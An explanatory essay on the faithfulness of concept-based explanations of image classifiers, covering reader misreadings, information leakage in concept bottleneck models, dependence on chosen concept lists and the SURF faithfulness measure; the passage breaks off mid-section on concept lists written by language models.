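Jacovi and colleagues use the running example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera makes the software read a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h, so the car goes too fast, and a bump the software has not detected throws it off the road. The misread sign is how the software represented the world, the debris helps to explain that representation, and the bump affected the outcome without affecting the representation. Jacovi and colleagues argue that if an explanation leaves out one of these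 parts, readers may fill it in incorrectly.

The explanation "The model labelled this photo a bedroom because it contains a bed" leaves out how the model represents the bed. A reader who fills that gap from her own experience will imagine that the model recognised the bed as she would. Jacovi and colleagues single out TCAV as a method that explicitly attributes symbolic representation to a model. But in TCAV, a word such as "stripes" describes only the photos an analyst collected, and a lay reader who sees just the word and the score cannot know this.

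The argument rests on earlier research on how people explain behaviour, not on a test of concept explanations. In one closely related study that Jacovi and colleagues cite, Ehsan and others (2021) found that computer science students and non-experts both attributed human-like minds to AI systems on the basis of explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language. Some technical education evidently doesn't prevent the mistake, and replacing numbers with words may encourage it.

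Jacovi and colleagues suggest three responses: design the AI to suit what people imagine, communicate what it can do, or make clear that it has no mind. For a concept explanation, the last two depend partly on wording. "The model saw a bed" invites readers to imagine a mind. The clumsier wording "Photos in which people had marked a bed were more likely to get this label" describes what the researchers found.

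Such a mistaken belief can last a long time. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if further observations of the AI don't contradict the reader's picture of it. An explanation that left a reader thinking a classifier understands beds would therefore count as successful as long as she saw only ordinary bedrooms. The standard also doesn't distinguish misreadings from unfaithful explanations, since either could lead to a contradiction.

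### Does it help to state the limits?

Giving people more information does not necessarily correct their misreadings. When the nine people in the *Explanation Navigator* interviews saw all three explanations side by side, they had everything they needed to answer the questions, but they tended to settle on one explanation, use it for every question, and treat the others as confirmation or ignore them. A chatbot that answered their questions with a suitable new explanation didn't reliably help either, because it didn't point out what was wrong with their reading of the first one.

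The researchers then tested a more direct approach online with 316 people, 71% of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI systems. Participants saw either how much each factor contributed to one applicant's score or curves like those in the interviews. One group had only the explanation, with a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation could not support the answer they wanted, and why. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied another explanation that did answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Four questions were about information the explanation stated, and six were about information it left unspecified.

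| Help before the test | Contributions: right on stated information | Contributions: right on unspecified information | Curves: right on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits stated in reply to questions | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits stated and a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped a good deal, but participants who had only that help still missed half of the unspecified questions about contributions and two-thirds of those about curves. With contributions, the chatbot seems to have done more than teach people to answer "cannot tell", because their scores on stated information rose by about 12 points. Those scores should have fallen if people had only become more inclined to give that answer. The chatbot could have encouraged it, since people asked 11 or 12 questions on average and more than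 three-quarters of these went beyond the explanation, so many participants must have read several times that the chatbot could not answer.

The comparison with the first group is still uneven because people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and the first group spent about 10, so extra time and practice could explain some of the improvement. The two chatbot groups spent almost equal time, which makes the benefit of a second explanation more convincing. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) had proposed choosing second explanations that add new information but share enough context with the first for readers to connect the two. In the first group, the published scores for contributions combine to 44.3% over the ten questions, but the reported total is 49.3%. A five-point error would not cancel gains of 18 to 44 points on unspecified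 information.

It is uncertain whether a fixed statement of limits printed beneath an explanation would work as well as the chatbot, which raised only the limit that mattered for the question, when someone was about to overlook it. Xuan and colleagues doubted that anyone could list everything an explanation leaves open, or that readers would know how to apply such a list. Müller and Klausing's general warning about railway photos had little effect.

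A developer who relies on ratings may also be tempted to leave out the limits of the contributions. Participants who learned about these limits, and got no second explanation, understood the explanation better than people who had seen only the short note, but they liked it less and rated it as less detailed.

If an explanation has room to state only one of its limits, that limit should probably address what readers most want to know. Of the questions about contributions that the explanation did not cover, the most common was what the applicant could change. A lender might therefore write, "Missed payments lowered your score. This does not tell you what would get you the loan." To test whether the second sentence helps, the lender could show it to only half of a group of readers and ask all of them what they would do next.

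## Can a concept score carry information that its name does not mention?

A lender can state the limits of an explanation and still mislead an applicant if the model's score for "missed payments" also reflects her postcode. This leakage makes the explanation unfaithful, and the applicant cannot detect it by reading carefully, because she sees only the concept's name.

Researchers have mostly studied leakage in concept bottleneck models, where any information that reaches the output must have come through the concept scores.

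### How a score picks up a second meaning

Suppose a model tells apart two invented species, the marsh finch and the hill finch. Both have yellow bellies, and they differ only in their bills, which are short in marsh finches and long in hill finches. The model has a single concept, "yellow belly", and works in three steps:

1. One part of the network takes in the photo and computes a score from 0 to 1 for "yellow belly". Marsh finches get 0.72 and hill finches get 0.78.
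2. The final layer receives this score and nothing else about the photo. It computes 40 × score − 30, which is −1.2 for a marsh finch, +1.2 for a hill finch and 0 for a score of 0.75.
3. The model outputs "hill finch" if the result is above 0 and "marsh finch" if it is below.

The model gets every bird right, and its explanation is "yellow belly" both times. The outputs differ because of the bill, which the explanation doesn't mention, so a reader who compares the two photos cannot tell why. Seeing the scores would not help her much, since she would probably take 0.78 to mean that the second belly is yellower or easier to see.

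Ordinary training can produce such scores. What Koh and colleagues call joint training adjusts both parts of the model together to reduce a weighted sum of the concept error and the output error. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If every finch scored 0.75 for "yellow belly", the average concept error would be 0.2877. If one species scored 0.72 and the other 0.78, it would be 0.2885, an increase of only 0.0008. But the output error would fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.26, because the score would now indicate the species. If the two errors have equal weight, this reduction is more than 500 times the increase in concept error. Checking concept accuracy would not reveal the difference, because both scores are above 0.5 and count as a correct "yes".

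Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) describe a similar case in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but a model can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. The final layer can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

### Leakage without a reward for it

Joint training rewards leakage, but leakage can also occur when researchers train the concept part first, freeze it, and only then train the final part on its scores. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested this sequential training on a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and the concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed all fours and fives, so the true answer for both concepts was always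 "no" and gave no help with the task. The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model gained the extra accuracy because the scores are graded. Each score reflects how close an image comes to counting as a four, and a nine generally comes closer than a zero. The scores therefore preserve some information about how the images differ, which the final part of the model can use.

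Many developers will leave out a concept that matters, though few would choose concepts that never occur. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, and the right output was "yes" when at least two of them held. Their jointly trained model had scores for only two of these concepts. Someone who knew only the true values of those two could be right at most 75% of the time, because they settle the answer when they agree but otherwise it depends on the missing concept. The model was right more than 90% of the time, and the researchers could partly recover the missing concept from either of its two scores.

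Adding a spare, unnamed score did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably capture the missing concept. The weights in the final part also made one named concept look more important than it was, so a reader who correctly read a ranking based on those weights would have overestimated that concept's importance.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem with real medical images. They trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, giving each model only one of the ten clinical concepts. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the true value of that concept. The table shows the size of the errors (lower is better), with averages calculated from the published figures for each concept.

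| How the grade was predicted | Average error with one concept | Range across the ten concepts | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true concept value | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

A jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with all ten, almost regardless of which one it used. Each concept's score evidently carried a good deal of information about the grade, beyond the concept it was named for. Margeloiu and colleagues say that sequential training performed much like using the true concepts. But it did slightly better on nine of the ten concepts and equally well on the other, which suggests a small leak of the kind Mahinpei and colleagues found.

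### Concepts with no meaning at all

If scores carry so much unnamed information, meaningless concepts should also work. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, again classifying each as odd or even. Each "concept" was a random rule that multiplied every pixel by a random number, added the results and gave "yes" if the total fell below a random threshold. They compared hard scores, which are either yes or no, with soft scores, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The figures are averages over ten runs.

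| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard scores | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that worked directly from the pixels reached 99% accuracy. Using 100 random rules and soft scores preserved most of that accuracy, although no rule meant anything to a person.

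The random rules had no names, but calling the first "whiskers" and the second "vinegar" would not have changed the accuracy, because the calculation does not use names. So when a developer reports that a concept bottleneck model is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, this is no evidence that the names fit. The digits are an easy case, since a few crude measurements separate them well, and random rules would probably do worse on photos of 200 bird species.

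### When can a name pass from a person to a machine?

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) set out a condition for a name to fit. Their theoretical framework starts with a person and a machine observing the same scene. The person divides it into human concepts, the properties she notices and can name, such as colour and shape. The machine turns it into a list of numbers, called a machine representation. People can communicate with the machine if they can move a name from a human concept to one of the numbers without changing what the name means.

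Marconato and colleagues imagine the person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the scene. She turns a knob and sees which numbers move. If turning the "colour" knob moves one number in a way she can follow, and no other knob moves it, she can safely call that number "colour". They call this condition alignment. In slightly simplified symbols, a score Mⱼ is aligned with a human concept Gᵢ if

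Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Nⱼ is random noise unrelated to the scene and μⱼ is a function that meets two requirements:

- as long as Gᵢ stays the same, Mⱼ does not change, even if someone forcibly changes everything else in the scene;
- as Gᵢ increases, the average value of Mⱼ always rises or always falls.

The finch model fails the first requirement. If someone keeps the belly yellow and turns the bill knob from short to long, the "yellow belly" score rises from 0.72 to 0.78. The model may still meet the second requirement. If white-bellied birds score about 0.1, turning the belly yellow raises the score, as a reader would expect from the name. Someone who tried only the belly knob would conclude that the name was right.

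The second requirement rules out, for example, a score that depends only on the belly but rises from white to pale yellow and falls again for deep yellow. Such a score would contain no information about the bill, but a reader who took a low score to mean "not yellow" would be wrong about the yellowest birds.

Alignment also depends on the person. Suppose instead that the hill finch's belly is a deeper yellow than the other finch's. A score that tracks the shade is aligned for a birder who thinks of yellowness as a matter of degree, but for someone who thinks of a belly as either yellow or not, the shade is a further property that the name does not mention. A developer could fix this by renaming the concept "deep yellow belly", but that would not help if the score tracked the bill.

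Marconato and colleagues use the framework to define leakage. They take a task whose answer depends only on properties that the concepts should not cover, and compare the best possible predictions with and without the concept scores:

leakage = best average log-probability of the right answer using the scores − best without them

In one of their examples, a model learns to score the shape and size of a small figure in the centre of an image. If those scores help to predict whether the figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left, they have leaked its position. In the finch example, a predictor without the scores can only guess at even odds, for an average log-probability of −0.69. A predictor with the scores can identify every bird, for an average of 0, so the leakage is the difference, 0.69.

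Marconato and colleagues prove that if the scores contain no information about the other properties, leakage is zero. Aligned scores meet that condition, so they cannot leak. They also argue the reverse, that zero leakage means the scores contain no such information. This seems wrong, because a "yellow belly" score could register a bird's posture and still show no leakage when the test only uses it to predict the species. A low result therefore shows only that a score leaks little on the task tested.

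### Beds that come with bedrooms

A score can also respond to things that usually appear with the concept. If nearly every bed in the training photos is in a bedroom, a network can score "bed" accurately from the curtains and the bedside lamp. A reader told that the model found a bed would almost always be right that the photo shows one, but would wrongly assume that the model had used the bed itself. She would discover this mistake only from an unusual photo, such as one of a bed in a field or a bedroom without a bed.

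Heatmaps that Margeloiu and colleagues made for their bird models suggest that a concept score can carry information its name does not mention. The wing-pattern score responded to the whole bird, and the leg-colour score did not respond mainly to the legs. The labels in that dataset are assigned by species, so anything that reveals the species also predicts the wing-pattern label. The researchers warn that heatmaps may be poorly suited to concept bottleneck models, so this evidence is weaker than their x-ray results.

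In Marconato and colleagues' framework, it matters whether one concept causes the other or the two merely occur together. Heating a metal bar changes its colour, so a person expects the colour score to change when she changes the temperature. Beds and lamps occur together only because people furnish bedrooms that way, and removing the lamp doesn't affect the bed. An aligned "bed" score should therefore fall when someone edits the bed out of an image but stay the same when they edit out only the lamp.

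Removing the correlation between concept scores during training is not enough to keep information about other concepts out of a score. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which removes this correlation, and could still predict each of three concepts about digits from the activations underlying any one score. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its square, although it determines the square.

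### Putting a number on leakage

Recent measures of leakage use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage. Task leakage occurs when a concept's score carries more information about the output label than the concept's true value does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the extra information is about another concept. For two equally common finch species that both have yellow bellies, the "yellow belly" score carries one bit of information about the species, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. The true value carries none because it is the same for both species, so the task leakage is one bit.

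*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much information about the label the soft scores add to the hard ones. In the finch example, this is also one bit. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes another measure based on information theory, but reports only an initial experimental test of it.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four types of model, each trained once. It measures inter-concept leakage slightly differently, by comparing pairs of predicted concepts with pairs of true ones. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for inter-concept leakage. ProbCBM, a newer variant, had about twice as much task leakage (0.108) and more than three times as much inter-concept leakage (0.041). Another variant, ECBM, had almost none of either (0.002 and 0.000).

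ECBM's leakage score is near zero because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Its concept scores could be free of leakage and still not explain why it gave a particular output. A developer who chose a model by its leakage score alone could therefore get less faithful explanations than a model with a small leak would give.

These measures can also miss a score that relies on something that usually appears with the concept. If every photo with a bed has a lamp and no other photo does, a lamp detector labelled "bed" carries the same information as a true "bed" label, so its leakage is zero. To detect the fault, someone has to remove the bed and leave the lamp, as the knob test requires.

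### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to use hard scores, which can only be "yes" or "no". In the finch model, 0.72 and 0.78 both become "yes", so the final layer can no longer separate the species. Accuracy falls to 50%, the most that "yellow belly" alone can provide for this task.

Hard scores have a smaller disadvantage when the listed concepts are enough to identify the right answer. Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft scores on two such tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts, and the other was to use 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", to predict a score that warns hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating. They counted the concepts for a photo or patient as right only if the model got all of them right.

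| Type of model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: warning score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential training | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint, with a weight of 0.1 on concept errors | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, with a weight of 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
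| Hard, predicting concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

With almost no weight on the concepts, the model named 82% of the birds correctly but made at least one concept mistake on 99.9% of the photos. Readers of its explanations would have seen many right answers with partly wrong reasons.

Models with plain hard scores did about 3 percentage points worse on the birds and 1.4 worse on the hospital task than the best soft model. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of that by predicting the concepts one after another, so that the prediction for "scales" could depend on the earlier one for "fur". By their approximate timings, training took five to seven times as long. The comparison on the birds is not quite fair to the soft models, which had a simpler final part. Predicting concepts in sequence also means that one concept can legitimately affect another. A "bed" score might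 reflect an earlier "pillow", so a reader should take it as the model's best guess about whether a bed is present, not as a sign that it found one in the photo.

Hard scores don't stop every leak. The random rules gave 78% accuracy with hard scores, compared with 50% for guessing. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant yes-or-no concepts can pass on unintended information. Ten yes-or-no answers together can sort images into as many as 1,024 groups, even though each answer alone can sort them into only two.

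When the list of concepts is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no scores for whatever the named concepts leave out. In their tests it closed the gap in accuracy between hard and soft models, and users could still correct the named concepts effectively. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, however, says that a side channel makes a model harder to interpret and correct. Still, the side channel keeps the unnamed information separate, so a developer can tell readers about it and can turn the channel off to see how far accuracy falls.

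Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score for the same purpose:

completeness = information about the right answer in the named concepts ÷ information in the concepts and the input together

The finch model would score 0, because knowing that a belly is yellow does nothing to separate the two species.

Developers can also penalise leaked information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) starts from the principle that a representation should contain all the information about its concept and nothing more, and penalises the excess. If such a penalty worked perfectly on the finch model, both species would get the same score and accuracy would again be 50%. Removing leaked information also removes the accuracy it provided, unless the developer adds a concept such as "long bill".

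Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty is meant to control leakage without removing it. During training, the researcher supplies the true values of all the concepts and penalises any remaining errors in the output. This encourages the model to keep information about each concept where a user can change it, and to store the rest elsewhere. On the bird photos, with only 22 of the 112 concepts available, a model with 500 extra unnamed numbers identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to avoid leakage. The named concepts were about equally accurate in both.

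The two models also gave their largest weights to mostly the same concepts. For each species, 4.3 of the top five matched on average, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched. But the five largest weights do not show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contribute in total. On at least a quarter of the photos, the leaky model was right and the leak-free one was wrong, so the unnamed numbers probably determined many of the leaky model's outputs.

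### Is a rough reason good enough?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful. On this argument, even a leak-free model can explain its predictions only partly when the list of concepts is incomplete, so there is little reason to accept its lower accuracy. But why a bird is a hill finch is a different question from why the model output "hill finch". A leak-free model's concepts can fully explain the output, because nothing else entered the final calculation, though they may not explain why the bird is a hill finch. A leaky model's concepts don't fully explain either.

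Still, many readers want only a rough reason. Someone identifying a bird on a walk may be content to learn that the app responded to a yellow belly, and if that mostly explains why it output "finch" and not "crow", she has learned something true. Freiesleben and König point out that simple explanations inevitably leave out some aspects of a model, and they do not count this as an error. Marconato and colleagues think that slight differences in meaning rarely disrupt communication, and that only the concepts used in an explanation need to be aligned. For example, an explanation of why an apple is ripe needs a reliable "red" but does not need a reliable "blue".

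A rough reason is not enough when the reader compares similar cases. "Yellow belly" helps to explain "finch", but it does not explain the choice of "hill finch" over "marsh finch". The two scores differ by only 0.06, yet that difference decides every output, so a developer cannot dismiss a leak just because the scores look almost the same.

The harm also depends on what information has leaked into the score. If it is the length of a bird's bill, a birdwatcher comes to little harm. But suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.75 for "missed payments", and applicants with identical repayment records score 0.72 in one postcode and 0.78 in the next. A refused applicant who is told the reason was "missed payments" will try to pay on time, which may help, but she has no reason to suspect that her address counted against her. A regulator who reads the same explanation could also miss the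 discrimination.

None of the experiments on leakage described here tested readers, so they do not show how often people would notice a leak. The finch example suggests that readers could hardly notice one from a single explanation. If they saw two explanations side by side, with the same concepts but different outputs, they could at least tell that something was missing.

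## How much does the explanation depend on the list of concepts chosen?

An explanation can use only the concepts on its list, so different lists can produce different explanations of the same model. Someone who reads one explanation cannot tell what another list would have produced. If an applicant's postcode counted against her but "postcode" is not on the list, the explanation can mislead her, even if the score called "missed payments" tracks missed payments and nothing else.

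### One classifier, two collections of photos

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how large these differences can be. They kept their 2022 scene classifier fixed and explained it with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 photos) and Pascal (10,103 photos), both with objects and their parts marked. They first fitted weighted sums like the bedroom formula. These concepts had the largest weights:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
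|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice-rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

(The paper's introduction has "skate-board" where its table has "scoreboard".)

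The first hockey list makes the classifier look sensible, and the second makes the same classifier look broken. Each list may be a fair summary of its photos. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photos and 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why "dog" is in the corn field list. Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or animal on a bed with little of the room visible, so "lamp" is less likely to get a large weight. "Bed" and "tree" come first in both columns, and a reader can reasonably trust a concept more if it still ranks high when the photos change.

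The researchers then used Network Dissection to name 123 of the classifier's units with each dataset. According to the main text, 60 units received very different names, but the appendix gives the number as 69. Unit 239, for example, was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Both names could be partly right if a unit responds to two unrelated things, but only 7 of the 69 units passed the method's 4% overlap threshold for both. Some of the others may respond to a shape or texture that is on neither list of concepts, so their names depend on which labelled objects happen to share it.

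In the third comparison, the researchers compared TCAV's arrows, the concept activation vectors. For each of 32 fairly common concepts, they computed one arrow from each dataset and measured the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was 0.078 according to the text and 0.087 according to a table. The layer has 512 activations, and two random arrows in that many dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so these pairs were only slightly more alike than random ones.

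Yet both sets of arrows detected their concepts well. Given one photo with the concept and one without, the ADE20k arrows ranked the photo with the concept higher 92.0% of the time on average, and the Pascal arrows 88.1%. Suppose a layer has only two activations, both of which are high in photos with ceilings. An arrow along the first activation and an arrow along the second will both detect ceilings, though they are at right angles. If the score for "office" rises with the first activation and falls with the second, TCAV will find that ceilings always push the model toward "office" when it uses the first arrow, and never when it uses the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the arrows, not the TCAV scores, so their result shows that the scores could change, but not how often they would.

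They also estimated how much of the classifier each dataset could explain at best. They replaced the classifier's final layer with a new one, trained on the probe photos to reproduce the original predictions from the same activations. The new layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They call these figures strict upper bounds, which is a little too strong, because people's marks can contain information that the activations lack. Still, a formula with a few dozen named concepts would probably do worse than a layer with all 512 activations. For a bird classifier tested on photos from its own collection, the new layer matched 89.3% of the predictions.

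Collecting more photos helps only with part of the problem. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give formulas for how far a measured match between a unit and a concept can stray from the true one. For the ranking measure used above, the margin at 95% confidence is

margin = √(3.69 ÷ (2 × f × (1 − f) × n))

where n is the number of photos and f is the share that contain the concept. For "dog", this gives about 14 percentage points with ADE20k and 4 with Pascal, although Pascal has half as many photos. But the formula assumes that the photos are a random sample of the kind the reader cares about. A million more photos of dogs asleep on beds would shrink the margin without making the collection any more like ordinary bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues accordingly recommend a probe dataset that resembles the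 model's training photos, while admitting that few suitable collections have concept labels.

### Can a model rely on a concept it finds hard to learn?

A person who reads "bathroom, because of the shower" will probably assume that the model found the shower first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this assumption is doubtful if showers are harder to learn than bathrooms. To compare how hard concepts and scenes are to learn, they trained simple concept detectors on the activations of a general-purpose image network and used the scene classifier's own results for the scenes.

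Their measure was normalised average precision. A detector ranks all the photos from most to least likely to show a bed. At each photo that does show a bed, the researchers calculate what share of the photos ranked so far, including that one, show beds. They then average those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%. Normalising adjusts the score as if every concept were equally rare, here as rare as one scene in 365.

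| | Concepts: median | Classes: median |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The concept figures look worse than they are, because almost any detector scores badly on something rare. Suppose a detector finds 90% of beds and raises a false alarm on 5% of other photos. If one photo in 365 had a bed, about 5% of its bed reports would be correct. If one photo in six had a bed, 78% would be correct. The same adjustment applies to the classes, so rarity does not explain the gap between them and the concepts. Some of the gap may come from training, since a whole network was trained to recognise the classes, while the concepts had only a simple detector on top of one. However, using activations from a scene-trained network made no significant difference. For the birds, some of the gap may also come from the species-level labels, which are wrong for some photos.

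Even if the gap is real, the model may still use the harder concepts, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. In the study, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five main concepts in its explanation all scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. A classifier could combine rough evidence of toilets, showers and bathtubs and recognise the room better than any of those objects, though real clues overlap, so the benefit would be smaller than in the five-detector example.

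A concept that is easy to learn is also not necessarily one that the model uses. "Shanties" scored 72.5%, far above the 20.4% for "indoor store", and was among the main concepts in the explanation for that scene, although few shops contain shanties. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that a concept must be learnable for an explanation to be correct, but that being learnable is not enough. The bathroom example suggests that even requiring concepts to be learnable is too strict if "learnable" means easier to learn than the class. A very low score is a good reason to suspect a concept, and to check it by removing the object from some photos and seeing whether the output changes.

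### The scanner mark that nobody listed

A missing concept does the most harm when a listed one can take its place. Adebayo and colleagues mention a 2019 study of a model that was trained to detect hip fractures and relied on the type of scanner. Imagine a simplified version that outputs "fracture" whenever an x-ray has the mark of a portable scanner in the corner, and never otherwise. The hospital uses that scanner for patients who are too ill to move, and many of them are old and have thin bones. Of 1,000 x-rays:

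| | Thin bone | Normal bone | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner mark | 400 | 100 | Fracture |
| No scanner mark | 100 | 400 | No fracture |

A developer now explains the model with a list of anatomical terms. The model output "fracture" for 400 of the 500 x-rays with thin bone and 100 of the 500 without, so the best-fitting formula is

fracture score = 0.2 + 0.6 × thin bone

With "scanner mark" on the list, the same procedure would give

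fracture score = 0 + 1 × scanner mark + 0 × thin bone

The explanation credits thin bone with an effect that came entirely from the mark. Leakage did not cause this error, since radiologists labelled the thin bones correctly.

A patient who reads "fracture, because of thin bone" will conclude that the model examined her bone. She may take the output as a second opinion that supports her doctor's, worry about osteoporosis, or expect the same result from another hospital. But a new x-ray on a fixed scanner would reverse the output even if her hip had not changed. Someone with a real fracture and no scanner mark would be falsely reassured to read that the model found no sign of thin bone. Both patients have read the explanation correctly, and a radiologist might also be misled, because thin bone is a medically sensible reason to suspect a fracture.

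Repeating the analysis may not expose the error either. Yan and colleagues test the stability of a unit's name by drawing 100 new samples from the probe photos, naming the unit each time, and reporting the names that together cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. This is more honest than reporting only the most common name, because a reader who saw "bus" 50 times and "tent" 45 times would know to be careful. They also prove a minimum probability that the reported names include the right one, but the proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and matches the unit better than any other by some margin. They imagine a chest x-ray model with a unit named "lung opacity" that actually responds to hospital markings. If the list has no entry for markings, the unit could be named "lung opacity" in all 100 runs.

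### Do discovered concepts solve the problem?

Methods such as CRAFT find concepts in the model's activations, so nobody has to think of scanner marks in advance. Many of these methods also have high reported faithfulness, but Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that some of that faithfulness comes from calculations the reader never sees.

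Researchers check an explanation by building a stand-in model that tries to reproduce the original model's output from the concepts found in a photo. Suppose the explanation for "car" shows wheels with an importance of 0.7 and windows with 0.3. One earlier kind of stand-in uses the strengths of the concepts to rebuild the original model's 2,048 activations, then runs that model's final layer on them. Another trains a separate neural network, with about a million adjustable numbers, to do the rebuilding. A good score shows that the output can be recovered from the concepts through a complicated calculation, but a reader has only the pictures of wheels and windows and the two importances. Neither stand-in uses the importances, so swapping 0.7 and 0.3 would leave the score unchanged.

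Kumar and Ahuja's measure, called SURF, uses the simplest stand-in they could find:

score for a label = sum of (importance × strength in the photo) over the label's concepts

It then compares the stand-in with the model on every label, in both raw scores and probabilities. The probability error is half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. If the model gives "car" 90% and "van" 10%, and the stand-in gives them 60% and 40%, the error is (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.3. Checking only whether the top labels match would miss this error, since both rank "car" first.

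They tested the measures on an image classifier for about 100 kinds of object, using explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation copied the weights of the classifier's final layer. They then replaced its importances with random numbers, and later its concepts too. The table gives the probability error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Explanation | Stand-in that rebuilds the activations | Stand-in with a trained network | SURF |
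|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

Only SURF detected the random importances. The trained network did best with the completely random explanation, much as random rules supported accurate digit classifiers in the leakage experiments. The network may have failed on the perfect explanation because it was trained badly, so it could be a better measure than this test suggests. But a measure that gives high scores to random explanations is no use for approving explanations.

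SURF gave probability errors from 0.195, for a sparse autoencoder, to 0.932 when applied to seven existing methods with five concepts per label. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but whether that follows depends on how much error a reader can tolerate, and they set no threshold. On a model that estimates age from a photo of a face, the sparse autoencoder's explanations missed the model's output by 3.67 years on average. The model itself missed people's real ages by 5.14 years, according to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. An error of under four years may be acceptable to someone who wants a rough idea of what led the model to estimate a high age.

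CRAFT's probability error was 0.878, about as bad as a random explanation's, yet its stand-in agreed with the classifier's top label for 90.6% of photos. The stand-in apparently put that label first by only a small margin where the classifier was confident. But CRAFT's importances were not designed as weights in a sum. For a reader who uses them only to rank concepts, the error may matter little, which would fit the good predictions people made about huskies and wolves. If a display is meant for readers to add up the numbers, as the bedroom formula is, SURF's standard is the right one.

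SURF applies only to explanations of the final layer, and it does not test whether anyone recognises the concepts. Discovered concepts also depend on a list once someone names them. If a method isolates the scanner mark but the naming program has only anatomical terms, the patient will still get an explanation about her bones.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can write a list for any task in minutes, which avoids the shortage of labelled photos. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3.5, by then an old model, for each class's most important features, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They repeated the whole process five times for a collection of 100 kinds of object and compared each pair of lists:

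overlap = concepts with a match in the other list ÷ all distinct concepts in the two lists

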